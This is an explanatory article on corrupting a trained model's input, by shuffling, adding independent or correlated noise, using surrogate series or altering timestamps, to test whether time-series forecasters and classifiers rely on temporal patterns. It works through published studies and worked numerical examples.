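# Corrupting a model's input to test whether it relies on temporal patterns

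## What the test asks and the terms it needs

Input corruption tests what information a trained model uses to make predictions. A researcher damages the model's input, leaves the model unchanged, and measures how much worse the output gets. With data recorded over time, researchers usually suspect that a model that should be tracking trends and cycles is instead relying on something simpler, such as the average of recent values. They usually damage the input by adding random noise or shuffling the time steps.

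In *LOTUS*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a language model that reads sensor signals together with a written question. To test whether the model could be answering from the wording of the question, or from how common each answer is, they shuffled the signal, replaced it with Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve), or set it to zero. They used 8,222 short accelerometer recordings, where the model names an activity such as walking or sitting, and 930 half-minute recordings of brain activity, where it names the stage of sleep. On the activity task, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 26.9% with shuffling, 26.5% with noise and 32.2% with zeros. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 28.3%. On the sleep task, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 45.2% under all three, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 45.3%.

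Do and colleagues concluded that the predictions depend on the numerical input, and their evidence supports no stronger conclusion. Shuffling did about as much harm as wiping out the signal, which doesn't show that the model relies only on order. The sleep figures are what one would expect from a model that gives the most common answer whenever the input is unlike its training data, and a shuffled brain recording is very unlike it. A model could behave that way whether or not it normally makes much use of order.

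### Windows, horizons and errors

A time series is a list of values recorded at successive times, for one or more variables. A forecasting model receives the latest stretch of the series, called the look-back window, and predicts the stretch that follows. The length of the predicted stretch is the forecast horizon. For example, *MODE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a forecasting model of the same name on ETTm1, a public dataset of seven variables recorded every 15 minutes from electricity transformers. The look-back window is 96 steps, or one day, and the horizons range from 96 steps to 720, or seven and a half days.

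Two measures of forecast error turn up almost everywhere. Write y for a true value and ŷ for the forecast of it, and take the sum over all H steps of the horizon and all V variables:

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/HV) Σ |ŷ − y|
- Mean squared error: MSE = (1/HV) Σ (ŷ − y)²

MSE gives large errors extra weight because it squares them. Suppose one forecast is off by 1 at each of four steps, while another is exact at three steps and off by 4 at the other. Both have an MAE of 1, but their MSEs are 1 and 4. So a corruption that causes occasional large errors will raise MSE more than MAE.

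### What a model can take from its history

Very simple forecasts give a baseline for judging what a neural network does with its look-back window. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, describes three. The mean forecast averages all past values and predicts that average for the whole horizon. The persistence forecast, which the chapter calls "naive", repeats the last observed value. The seasonal repeat takes the value from the same point in the previous cycle, so last Wednesday's sales become the forecast for this Wednesday. The mean is the best possible forecast for values that scatter randomly around a fixed level, persistence for a random walk, and the seasonal repeat for a series where each value equals the one a cycle earlier plus random noise. Such simple forecasts can be hard to beat. The chapter cites Morlidge's finding that, across several businesses, half of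 the forecasts in use did no better than persistence.

Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* treats the mean and persistence as two extremes, since the mean weighs all of history equally and persistence uses only the last value. They also respond very differently to corrupted input. To see this, let the window have L steps, and add independent noise with variance s² to each.

| Forecast | After shuffling the whole window | Expected rise in MSE from the noise |
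|---|---|---|
| Mean | Unchanged | s²/L |
| Persistence | Repeats a random value from the window | s² |
| Seasonal repeat | Repeats a random value from the window | s² |

With 96 steps and a noise variance of 0.25, the noise adds about 0.003 to the error of the mean forecast and 0.25 to that of persistence, though both are very simple forecasts.

A more flexible model can use four kinds of information in its window. The simplest is the overall level, which doesn't depend on order because rearranging the values leaves their average unchanged. The second is the last value. The third is linear dependence on earlier values, which covers whatever a weighted sum of past values with fixed weights can capture: trend, seasonality, and autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a series and itself some number of steps earlier. (Persistence is also such a sum, with all the weight on the last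 value, but it is simple enough to list separately.) The fourth is nonlinear structure that depends on order, where the effect of one value depends on what came before it. For example, rain raises a river more when the previous day's rain has already soaked the ground, and no fixed set of weights can express that.

A model relies on a property if removing that property, with all else unchanged, would make its predictions worse. By that definition, "the model relies on temporal patterns" can mean that it uses the last value, linear dependence, or nonlinear structure, which are very different abilities. Even the persistence forecast, which repeats the last value, qualifies, because shuffling its input makes its predictions on a random walk much worse.

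Which of these four a dataset contains also matters. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, MODE averages an MSE of 0.388 on ETTm1, while DLinear, a model made of two linear layers, averages 0.403. That suggests much of what can be forecast in ETTm1 is linear, though it does not show that MODE forecasts it linearly. Preprocessing can also remove one of the four. Do and colleagues rescale every channel to a mean of zero and a variance of one before it enters the network, so their model never receives the absolute level.

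### The test in four steps

The procedure itself is short.

1. Run the trained model on data held back from training and record its error, the clean error.
2. Corrupt the look-back windows, by shuffling them or by adding noise scaled to each variable, and leave the model's weights as they are.
3. Run the model again and score it against the same targets as before. The true future values have to stay untouched, or the error would rise simply because the targets had become harder to predict.
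4. Put other models through the same corruption and compare the rises.

*Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) illustrates the first three steps. Its model, a neural network called TG-CNN, predicts hospital admission among elderly patients from the sequence of events in their medical records. The researchers shuffled the order of events within each of about 63,000 test patients' histories, 50 times over, keeping the event codes and the model's weights the same. Most scores got worse, which shows that the model uses order. These included the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who was admitted above one who was not (0.5 is guessing). But a model can rely on temporal patterns and still predict less well than models that ignore order. On unshuffled data, TG-CNN had an AUC of 0.702, compared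 with 0.733 for LASSO, a linear method, and 0.710 for a random forest, neither of which takes order into account. Recall, the share of actual admissions that the model catches, went up under shuffling, so anyone who measured only recall would have seen an improvement.

The fourth step can distinguish models that score similarly on intact data. *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025) applied a shuffle to a range of models that classify fetal monitoring recordings. Three of them had nearly the same AUC before shuffling: 0.833 for a standalone model called CL-embedding, 0.834 for the same embedding feeding a small Llama language model, and 0.824 for a convolutional network. After shuffling, they scored 0.816, 0.664 and 0.675, respectively. Most of the information the standalone embedding uses therefore survives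 the loss of order.

### Where the procedure comes from

The logic goes back to permutation importance, which Breiman proposed in *Random Forests* (2001) as a way to interpret a forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on an answer. Each tree trains on only part of the data. Breiman took the examples each tree had not seen, shuffled the values of one variable among them, ran them down the tree, and reported the percentage increase in the forest's misclassification. In one test, the forest had to predict the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues, and shuffling the votes on just one issue tripled the error.

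Breiman also found that, in a set of diabetes data, adding the second most important variable to the most important one reduced the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the second mostly repeated what the first already contained. A high importance score reflects how a particular forest uses a variable, and another forest might do almost as well without it. Time series are full of this kind of repetition. For example, an electrical transformer's temperature at 3:15 carries most of the information in its temperature at 3:00.

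In *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, Sood and Craven (2021) present TIME, a method that works in three stages instead of permuting time steps one by one. It first replaces a variable's entire series with the series from another case, such as another patient, and checks whether the model's loss goes up. If it does, a binary search narrows down the stretch of time responsible. The method then shuffles the patient's own values within that stretch, changing only their order. At each stage, the test counts how many of N permutations give a loss no higher than the original. If n of them do, the p-value is (n + 1)/(N + 1), so with 200 permutations it cannot fall below 1/201.

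The last stage matters because a model can depend on a variable's history without depending on its order. For example, a model that uses only a patient's highest heart rate over two days can be thrown off by another patient's readings, but shuffling the patient's own readings won't affect it. Sood and Craven applied the method to a recurrent network, a type that reads a series step by step, trained to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a stay. Of 76 variables, 31 mattered to the model, almost always in the later hours, and for some of those the order mattered too. A network retrained on just the selected variables and windows reached an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original and an average of 0.801 for networks given random selections. This is good evidence for the choice of variables and windows but little evidence for the findings on order, since the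 retrained network still received its values in sequence. The support for the findings on order comes from synthetic data, where Sood and Craven knew the right answer in advance and the method recovered it reliably once the test set was large enough.

### One number, two readings

Researchers who run this kind of test do not agree on which result is good. Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the ETTm1 inputs, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, and found that MODE's error grew by no more than 10% at every horizon except the shortest. They present this as evidence that the model is resilient and can be trusted with noisy data. *Signals, Concepts, and Laws* (2025) divides the MSE on noisy input by the MSE on clean input and labels the result "lower is better". Its own model, DORIC, averages 1.12, compared with 1.47 for FEDformer, an older forecaster. *EIDOS* (2026) also measures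 robustness by dividing the error on noisy input by the error on clean input.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *From Images to Signals*, interpret a large rise in error as a good sign. They turned time series into pictures and gave them to vision models already trained on ordinary images. On ETTm1, which Chen and colleagues also used, shuffling all the time points raised the error by 118.4%, and swapping the two halves of the window raised it by 242.3%. They concluded from results like these that the vision models are "very likely making effective use of temporal patterns".

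Their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Zhao and colleagues ran the same corruptions on an ablation, a version of the model with a part removed or replaced. In this one, a single linear layer replaced the main network, and the full shuffle still raised its error on ETTm1 by 98.4%. So most of the effect can appear in a model that can do little more than weigh past values. The vision models also weren't always more sensitive than their replacements. When the researchers shuffled only the first half of the window on a dataset of illness counts, error rose by 21.3% for the vision model and by 69.3% for a small attention-based replacement.

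Both readings can be true of one model. Mild noise leaves a daily cycle easy to see, while a shuffle destroys it, so a good forecaster might predict almost as well with the noise and fail under the shuffle. A small rise in error is ambiguous on its own, because a model that ignored its input and always predicted the same number would score a ratio of exactly 1.00, better than DORIC. The clean error helps rule out such a model. MODE's clean error is among the lowest in its comparison, so it is clearly using its input somehow.

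It is harder to tell how MODE does so. If the noise is in standardised units, as is usual for this dataset, a standard deviation of 0.5 would add 0.25 to the MSE of any forecast that simply repeats the last value. MODE's MSE at the longest horizon is 0.467 and grew by at most a tenth of that, so if the units are standardised, MODE is not just repeating the last value. But the MSE would also rise only slightly for the mean forecast, or for a model that finds a real trend by averaging over many steps. The exception at horizon 96 doesn't settle the question either. Forecasts of the near future probably depend more on recent values, so noise would increase their error more. But the clean MSE at that horizon is also lower, at 0.324, so the same increase of 0.04 would be 12% at the shortest horizon and under 9% at the longest.

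## Choosing how to corrupt the input

The information a corruption removes determines what the test can show. The table compares the main options for a window with several variables. Its last column covers links between variables at the same moment, such as two sensors that rise together.

| Corruption | Level | Value distribution | Last value | Autocorrelation | Seasonality | Links between variables |
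|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise added | Nearly kept | Widened | Blurred | Weakened | Kept, under noise | Weakened |
| Correlated noise added | Shifted | Widened | Blurred | Altered | Partly hidden | Weakened |
| Replacement by noise | Lost, unless the noise has the same mean | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Flat line or masking | Lost, unless the line sits at the mean | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
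| Full shuffle | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept if all variables share one new order |
| Block shuffle | Kept | Kept | Usually lost | Kept within blocks | Kept if blocks are whole cycles | Kept if all variables share one new order |
| Exchange of halves | Kept | Kept | Lost | Nearly kept | Kept, perhaps out of step | Kept |
| Timestamps removed or shifted | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept in the values, cut off from the calendar | Kept |
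| Phase-randomised surrogate | Kept | Roughly Gaussian | Lost | Kept | Period kept, timing lost | Kept if all variables share the random phases |
| Amplitude-adjusted surrogate | Kept | Kept | Lost | Roughly kept | Period kept, timing lost | Lost, unless the method is adapted |

### Reordering the values

Two ways of reordering the same input can act very differently. For example, the window 2, 4, 6, 4, 4, 6, 8, 6 has a four-step cycle that rises by 2 with each repeat, so the next four values are 6, 8, 10, 8. Shuffling the window might give 6, 4, 2, 6, 8, 4, 6, 4, while exchanging its two halves gives 4, 6, 8, 6, 2, 4, 6, 4. The average is 5 in all three versions.

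Now give each version to four simple forecasts. Three of them are the mean, persistence and the seasonal repeat. The fourth repeats the last cycle and adds the change in the average from the first half of the window to the second. These are their mean squared errors, with the shuffle column averaged over every possible order:

| Forecast | Original window | Halves exchanged | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
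| Mean | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Persistence | 6 | 18 | 14 |
| Seasonal repeat | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Seasonal repeat plus trend | 0 | 36 | 17.4 |

Exchanging the halves of the input does more harm than a shuffle to every forecast that uses order, although it changes the order much less, keeping 94 of the 95 neighbouring pairs in a 96-step window. It does this harm by turning a rising trend into a clear falling one, which the fourth forecast then extends. A shuffle mostly leaves no trend to extend. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found that exchanging the halves raised error on ETTm1 about twice as much as a full shuffle did. A large rise in error under the exchange suggests that the model follows the trend or the latest values, not that the exchange has removed more temporal information.

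The exchange can also shift the timing of a cycle. In the example, each half is one whole cycle, so the peaks still line up with the seasonal repeat. But if the window is a single day, the exchange puts the afternoon before the morning.

A block shuffle divides the input window into blocks of equal length and reorders them, keeping the order within each block. The block length determines which patterns survive. With a week of hourly readings, one-day blocks preserve the daily cycle and scramble only the order of the days, while three-hour blocks disrupt the daily cycle too. If a model's error rises only with the shorter blocks, the model probably relies on the daily cycle but not on the order of the days. Shuffling blocks of either length usually changes the last value as well, so a researcher who wants to exclude the effect of persistence should keep the final block in place.

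### Why added noise leaves the order in place

Independent noise changes every value but keeps the values in their original time order. For a variable with a variance of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 multiplies the autocorrelation at every nonzero lag by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A correlation of 0.9 between readings a day apart becomes 0.72, so the daily pattern remains detectable.

The Fourier transform makes it easier to see what the noise does hide. It rewrites a series as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, an amplitude (its height) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Independent noise has the same power at every frequency, on average, whereas most recorded series have large slow waves and small fast ones. In a 96-step window, a wave of amplitude A has a power of (96A/2)² at its own frequency, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected power of 96 × 0.25 = 24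 at every frequency. A daily cycle of amplitude 1 has a power of 2,304, which is 96 times that of the noise. A fast ripple of amplitude 0.1 is hard to make out because its power is 23, about the same as the noise. Hiding the daily cycle equally well would take noise with a standard deviation of 4.9, about seven times the cycle's own.

What independent noise mainly tests, then, is reliance on fast detail and on single values, above all the last one.

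Koohfar (2025), in *Structured Noise Modeling for Enhanced Time-Series Forecasting*, makes a related criticism of training with noise. Independent noise adds jitter to a series, but forecasts are usually smooth curves with smoother errors, so a network trained to remove independent noise may learn only to remove jitter. Koohfar added either independent noise or smooth noise, in which neighbouring errors resemble each other, to a model's forecasts and trained a second network to clean them up. On electricity data, 96 steps ahead, the mean squared error was 0.230 for the forecasting model alone, 0.211 with smooth noise and 0.316 with independent noise. These results are about training, but they show that the two kinds of noise can have opposite effects on a forecaster.

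### Correlated noise

The usual way to make correlated noise is to let each error carry over part of the one before:

n(t) = ρ n(t−1) + s√(1 − ρ²) ε(t)

Here ε(t) is a fresh Gaussian value with variance 1, and ρ sets how much of the previous noise value carries over, with ρ = 0 giving independent noise. The square root keeps the standard deviation at s for any ρ, so a researcher can change the correlation without changing the amount of noise.

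Correlated errors cancel less than independent ones when a model averages over many steps. Over a 96-step window, noise with ρ = 0.9 adds about 17 times as much variance to the average as independent noise of the same size. With a noise variance of 0.25, the mean forecast's error is expected to rise by about 0.003 under independent noise and 0.045 under correlated noise. The persistence forecast's error rises by 0.25 in both cases, because that forecast uses only one value. Correlated noise therefore disrupts slow patterns that independent noise barely affects. *ARTA* (2026), which tests time-series anomaly detectors, also treats correlated noise as the harder of the two.

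Noise is harder to separate from a signal when the two vary on the same timescale, so more correlation does not always make noise harder to remove. *Matching of signal, noise and hardware timescales for filtering and forecasting* (2026) trained a network built in hardware to recover a regular signal from correlated noise. The network recovered it better when the noise varied much faster or much slower than the signal. Noise on the same timescale as a particular pattern is therefore the better choice for hiding that pattern.

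The choice of corruption can also change which model looks robust. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (2026) added noise to the weather forecasts that solar-power models take as input, and recorded the noise strength at which each deep network began to beat LightGBM, a decision-tree method that handles each time step separately. With independent noise, the networks overtook LightGBM at low strengths, such as about 0.06 for a transformer called PatchTST in one zone, but with strongly correlated noise, some of the shallower or non-sequential networks never did.

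*Baguan-TS* (2026) uses three types of noise: independent Gaussian noise, a random walk (whose errors accumulate over time), and a sine wave of random frequency and phase with a little Gaussian noise added. The sine wave is useful for this test because it adds a false cycle, which should harm a model's predictions more if the model relies on seasonality than if it relies on the average.

### Flat lines, replacement and added noise on one network

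In *Deep learning model using continuous skin temperature data predicts labor onset*, Basavaraj, Grant and colleagues (2024) tried three corruptions on the same network, which uses skin temperature from a smart ring to predict how many days remain until a pregnant woman goes into labour. One part of the network compresses each day's 288 five-minute readings into 64 numbers, and a recurrent part then reads the days in order. The researchers split 54 pregnancies that ended in spontaneous labour into nine groups of six, and tested a network on each group after training it on the other eight. A week before labour, the predictions were off by an average of −0.08 days, with a spread of 1.63 days.

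They then ran the trained network on damaged records:

- They flat-lined the temperatures, setting them to zero, for all days, the first ten, the last five or a random ten.
- They replaced the first ten, the last five or a random ten days with Gaussian noise.
- They added Gaussian noise to the existing temperatures, for all days or for the same three selections.

Every version of the flat line raised the error substantially, and the last five days seemed especially important, even though the other partial versions flattened twice as many days. Replacing data also reduced accuracy. But adding noise raised the error only slightly, and Basavaraj and colleagues call the model resilient to noise. They describe these increases in words rather than figures, so their results support only a broad comparison.

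The network most likely needs the temperatures of the last few days but not their five-minute detail. Noise with a standard deviation of 1°C on each reading shifts the average of a day's 288 readings by only about 0.06°C, so it would barely affect a network that uses daily averages or the slow rise and fall over a day. Flat-lining a day would remove all the information such a network uses. Someone who had run only the added noise might therefore have concluded that the network makes little use of the temperatures. None of the three corruptions shows that the network needs the order of the readings, because flat-lining and replacement also destroy the temperature level.

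Using zero for the flat line can also cause a problem in this network. The recurrent part has a masking layer that skips zeros, because the researchers pad short records with them. If a flat-lined day reaches that layer as zeros, the network receives a shorter record instead of a flat temperature. Every record starts on day 240 of pregnancy, so a shorter one could look like a record from an earlier stage. A flat line at the woman's own average temperature would avoid this problem and preserve her overall temperature level.

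### Corrupting one moment at a time

The finding about the last five days suggests that one can also choose where in the window to corrupt the input. In *OccStress*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on forecasting models for self-driving cars. The models receive the current three-dimensional grid and up to four earlier ones, spaced half a second apart, and predict the next three seconds. Each cell in a grid is either empty or labelled with a class such as car or road. The score, mIoU, is the overlap between the predicted and true cells of each class, averaged over the classes.

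Zheng and colleagues corrupted one grid at a time and left the other inputs and the targets clean. They averaged the results over ten severe corruptions and 4,519 test cases from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Corrupting the current grid lowered the five models' scores by 17.46% to 22.74%. Applying the same corruptions to the earliest grid that all five models receive, from 1.5 seconds earlier, lowered the scores by 0.08% to 1.19%.

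Corrupting one earlier grid at a time is not enough to show that a model ignores history, because grids half a second apart are nearly the same and the model could recover the lost information from neighbouring grids. Zheng and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which they corrupted all the earlier grids together and kept the current one clean. In that test, the score of a model called COME fell from 34.52 on clean input to 33.67, a drop of 2.5%. Corrupting only the current grid lowered it to 31.15, a drop of 9.8%. Across three datasets and five models, corrupting the history was less harmful than corrupting the current grid, or the current grid and the one before it, in 14 of 15 cases.

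History seems to matter less than the present for these models, much as it does for persistence. A follow-up test on I²-World, another of the five, also suggests this. While training the model to reconstruct grids, before any forecasting, the researchers filled the slots meant for history with smoothed copies of the current grid. Its reconstruction score rose from 81.88 to as much as 83.82. Some of the benefit of those slots evidently came from the smoothing and the extra capacity.

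### Removing, shifting and mismatching timestamps

Some models receive the date and time of each value as well as the value. Corrupting only these timestamps tests whether the model uses them, because the values and their order stay the same.

Wang, Cheng and Liu (2025), in *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?*, corrupted the timestamps given to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that they prompted to forecast from numbers and timestamps written as text. On wind data, the mean squared error was 1,557 with correct timestamps, 1,571 when they were all shifted forward by a fixed amount, 2,195 when they were shifted backward, and 3,278 when they were removed. A shift changes the clock times but keeps the intervals between readings, so the small effect of the forward shift suggests that the model depends more on the intervals than on the exact hour. The larger effect of the backward shift fits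 that explanation less well. The effect of removing the timestamps is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe removal as treating the series as unordered, so some of the added error may come from losing the order rather than the dates.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Put the World Back*, separate these possibilities better. They gave language models two multiple-choice tasks. In one, a basketball game's events appear in order with one missing, next to a table of scores, and the model picks the missing event. In the other, the model receives news summaries, a series that scores conflict and cooperation, and a scrambled list of times, and it has to put the events in order. The researchers replaced the times with offsets (so many seconds or hours from a reference point), removed them, or attached them to the wrong events. The accuracies of one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, were as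 follows:

| Timestamps | Basketball (150 questions) | News (160 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97.3% | 52% |
| Offsets only | 98.7% | 40% |
| Removed | 94.7% | 12% |
| Attached to the wrong events | 86.7% | 32% |

In the basketball task, the model hardly needs the times, since the events are already in order and the table marks the gap. In the news task, only the times show the order, and accuracy falls to 12% without them. That figure overstates the loss, because many of the model's runs never chose an option, which put it below the 25% expected from guessing. The drop from 52% to 40% when offsets replace the dates is better evidence that the model uses actual dates, because offsets preserve both order and spacing. Sonnet-5, a stronger model, still scored 43% on the news task without timestamps, probably because it remembered the events.

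A test on ordinary days may miss a model's reliance on the calendar. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) varied how large forecasting models receive calendar information. Within a single model, changing the format changed the error by up to 83% on holidays but by no more than 9.9% on other days. A model can infer from recent values that a day is a normal Tuesday, but not that it is a public holiday. Researchers who shift timestamps should therefore report holidays separately.

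### Surrogate series

Shuffling a series destroys its linear and nonlinear structure together, and surrogate series are meant to separate them. A surrogate is a copy of a series that keeps chosen statistics, usually the autocorrelation, and is otherwise random. Physicists developed the method to check whether a series contains any nonlinear structure. They calculate a measure of structure, such as how well past values predict the next one, on the real series and on many surrogates. Schreiber and Schmitz (2000) explain in *Surrogate time series* that 19 surrogates are enough for a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the real series gives a lower prediction error than all 19, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis, the simple explanation that the surrogates represent.

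A shuffled series is the crudest surrogate. Its null hypothesis is that the values are independent draws from one distribution, which hardly any series worth forecasting would satisfy. The phase-randomised surrogate allows for autocorrelation. For a window of N values, the steps are:

1. Take the Fourier transform, which gives N complex numbers X(0) to X(N−1). The size of each is the amplitude of one wave, and its angle is the phase.
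2. Leave X(0) alone, because it holds the average. For every k between 0 and N/2, draw a random angle φ between 0 and 2π and multiply X(k) by e^(iφ). This moves the wave's peaks without changing its height.
3. Set X(N−k) to the complex conjugate of the new X(k), so that the two halves of the transform mirror each other. Without this symmetry the result would not be a series of real numbers. If N is even, leave X(N/2) as it was.
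4. Take the inverse transform.

The surrogate has the same average, variance and power at every frequency as the original data. The null hypothesis is that the data come from a stationary linear process with Gaussian noise, where "stationary" means that the statistics don't change over time. Bradley and Kantz (2015), in *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited*, explain that the autocorrelation, or equivalently the power spectrum, describes such a process completely, so if the null hypothesis is true, the randomisation has removed nothing important.

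Adding up many waves with random phases gives roughly Gaussian values, so this surrogate doesn't resemble data such as rainfall, which is never negative and often zero. To fix this, the amplitude-adjusted version replaces the data with Gaussian numbers in the same rank order, randomises their phases, and then puts the original values back in the rank order of the result. Its null hypothesis is a stationary Gaussian linear process recorded through a fixed, increasing measurement function. Look-back windows are often short and strongly correlated, and Schreiber and Schmitz warn that on such series this method flattens the spectrum, moving power away from the main cycle.

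The iterative version, which has the same null hypothesis, starts by shuffling the data, then alternates two corrections. It resets the amplitudes of the waves to those of the original data while keeping the current phases, and then swaps the original values back in by rank. Each correction slightly spoils the other, so the method repeats them until the order stops changing. The match is closer than in the non-iterative version but still imperfect. Unlike plain phase randomisation, both amplitude-adjusted methods can introduce relations between the phases. *Surrogate-assisted network analysis of nonlinear time series* (2016) found that this happened on one astronomical record and affected the outcome of the test.

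#### Using surrogates on a forecasting model

Applying this method to a trained forecaster rather than to data raises a problem that shuffling does not. Suppose a researcher randomises the phases of the look-back window and scores the forecast against the true future. The peaks have moved, so even a perfect linear forecaster will continue the wrong curve and do badly. The rise in error therefore does not show whether the forecaster relies on nonlinear structure in particular.

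One way around this problem is to make a single surrogate of the window and the future together, then cut it in two. The expected squared error of a linear forecast depends only on averages and autocorrelations, which the surrogate keeps, so a linear forecaster should do about as well as before. If a neural network does worse, it may have been using nonlinear structure. This method is an exception to the rule that the targets stay untouched, and it needs a linear model as a check. Models that assign one label to a whole recording don't have this problem, because their target doesn't continue the input.

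When the input has several variables, the researcher must also decide whether to randomise them together. In *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings*, Memar and Dehghani (2026) used a linear model to reconstruct the signal at one electrode on or in the brain from the signals at the others. They repeated the analysis on phase-shuffled, iterative and block-shuffled surrogates. Performance fell substantially, and they concluded that the model depends on structure over time and across channels.

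The claim about time is doubtful. Their basic model uses only the other electrodes' values at the same instant, so it has no past values to rely on. They also drew the surrogates separately for each channel, which breaks the links between electrodes and could alone explain the fall. Giving the model values from up to 60 milliseconds earlier as well raised its score on scalp recordings only from 0.908 to 0.910, which supports this explanation. Schreiber and Schmitz's remedy is to add the same random phases to every channel. This preserves the relations between channels and randomises only their common phase.

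#### Trends and other changes over time

All of these surrogates assume a stationary series, but the data people most want to forecast are often not stationary. In *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series*, Guarín López, Orozco Gutierrez and Delgado Trejos (2010) compared 1,024 values from a linear process, a damped oscillation whose period drifted slowly around 50 steps, with 99 iterative surrogates. The test rejected the null hypothesis, which would normally count as evidence of nonlinear structure, even though the process was linear. It did so because the surrogates, unlike the original series, had the drift spread evenly over their whole length.

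A trend distorts the surrogate even in a short window. The Fourier transform treats the window as one cycle of a repeating signal, so a window that ends higher than it starts has a sudden jump where one cycle meets the next. Randomising the phases spreads that jump across the surrogate as fast ripples. Schreiber and Schmitz measure the mismatch as the squared difference between the first and last values, divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. In their example, a mismatch of 0.45% makes the surrogate visibly rough, and cutting the series from 1,500 values to 1,350 with matching ends removes the roughness. The mismatch for the eight-value window used earlier is 16/24, or 67%. Trimming would leave little of a window like that, but a researcher can instead append the series' mirror image so that the ends always meet.

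To preserve the drift, Guarín López and colleagues randomise only the phases of the faster waves and leave the slow ones unchanged. With these truncated surrogates, the test no longer rejected the linear process. The researcher must choose the cutoff frequency by trial. If it is too low, the surrogates lose the trend again. A cutoff that is too high makes them almost copies of the original, so a model could rely heavily on nonlinear patterns and show no rise in error.

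## Setting the amount of noise for each variable

A shuffled window reuses the original values, so the researcher has no size to set. Added noise can be of any size, and a forecasting model often reads several variables in different units. The usual rule for variable j at time step t is:

x̃_j(t) = x_j(t) + α s_j ε_j(t)

Here x_j(t) is the original value, ε_j(t) is a fresh Gaussian value with variance 1, s_j is a scale chosen for that variable, and α is the noise level, which is the same for every variable. If a temperature has a scale of 5°C, α = 0.2 gives noise with a standard deviation of 1°C.

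Adding the same raw amount of noise to every variable would make the result depend on the units. For example, *TWIG* (Venkatasubramanian, Barajas-Solano et al., 2026) forecasts water pressure and salinity underground near a coast. One unit of noise would be negligible for a pressure in pascals but could be much larger than a salinity measured as a fraction, and switching from pascals to kilopascals would make the pressure noise a thousand times stronger. With the rule above, a change of units multiplies x_j and s_j by the same factor, so the test stays the same. If each variable already has a standard deviation of 1, the raw amount equals α.

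The researcher should calculate s_j only from data that precede the forecast, either the training set or the look-back window. If the calculation included the values to be predicted, a window just before a sudden jump, which is already harder to forecast, would get more noise than a window before a calm spell.

### Choices of scale

The choice of s_j can change the noise more than the choice of α does. Take a smooth daily cycle that swings between −1 and 1, recorded every 15 minutes:

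| Scale | Value for this cycle |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation over many days | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation within a six-hour window | 0.09 around the peak, 0.43 on the steepest part |
| Standard deviation of step-to-step changes | 0.05 |
| Median absolute deviation, times 1.4826 | 1.05 |
| Amplitude | 1 |

At α = 0.2, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.21 on one of these scales and 0.01 on another, so "we added 20% noise" means little unless the scale is also given.

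Venkatasubramanian and colleagues tested their model, TWIG, which reads ten successive states of a simulated groundwater system and forecasts the next 60 by feeding its own predictions back in. They disturbed the ten initial states by a fixed fraction, α, of each variable's training-set standard deviation and left the later, true states unchanged. Error rose with the noise for every model, and TWIG's stayed the lowest at every level. An advantage of this scale is that a given α means the same physical disturbance in every window. But even at a small α, the noise can be large compared with the model's error. TWIG's root-mean-square error on clean inputs is 0.0136 in standardised units, so noise at α = 0.05 would be nearly four times as large.

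*EIDOS* scales the noise by the standard deviation within the look-back window, which is up to 2,048 steps long. Its model, also called EIDOS, is pretrained on a large collection of series and forecasts new ones without further training, so it is convenient to take the scale from each new series as it arrives. The test covers 97 forecasting tasks, with α from 0 to 0.8, and measures error with the CRPS, which scores forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of values. At α = 0.8, EIDOS's CRPS was about 31% above its clean value, while the two rival models' errors rose by more than 50%. With this scale, quiet windows get little noise and busy ones get a lot, as the six-hour windows in the table show. If the model relies most on its history during quiet periods, the test will understate that reliance.

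Bińkowski, Marti and Donnat (2018) scaled noise by step-to-step changes in *Autoregressive Convolutional Neural Networks for Asynchronous Time Series*. They gave their convolutional network the past 60 observations of a series and disturbed every fifth one by up to six times the standard deviation of the changes. They disturbed only the recorded values, not the inputs that give the time between observations or their source. Their network was the most robust of those compared, even though it gave the disturbed observations more weight as the noise increased. Unlike the usual kind of noise, theirs moved all twelve disturbed values in a window in the same direction by the same amount, which also shifted the window's average.

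Engineers often state the amount of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, as Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SynTSBench*, do for synthetic series:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(variance of the signal / variance of the noise)

If s_j is the standard deviation of the signal, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels is another way of writing α, since α = 10^(−SNR/20). A ratio of 20 dB corresponds to α = 0.1, 0 dB to α = 1, and −10 dB, the noisiest setting in *SynTSBench*, to α = 3.16. The two can differ on real data because a recorded series already contains measurement noise, so a researcher can only compare the added noise with the signal and its existing noise together. Tan and colleagues know the clean signal because they generated it.

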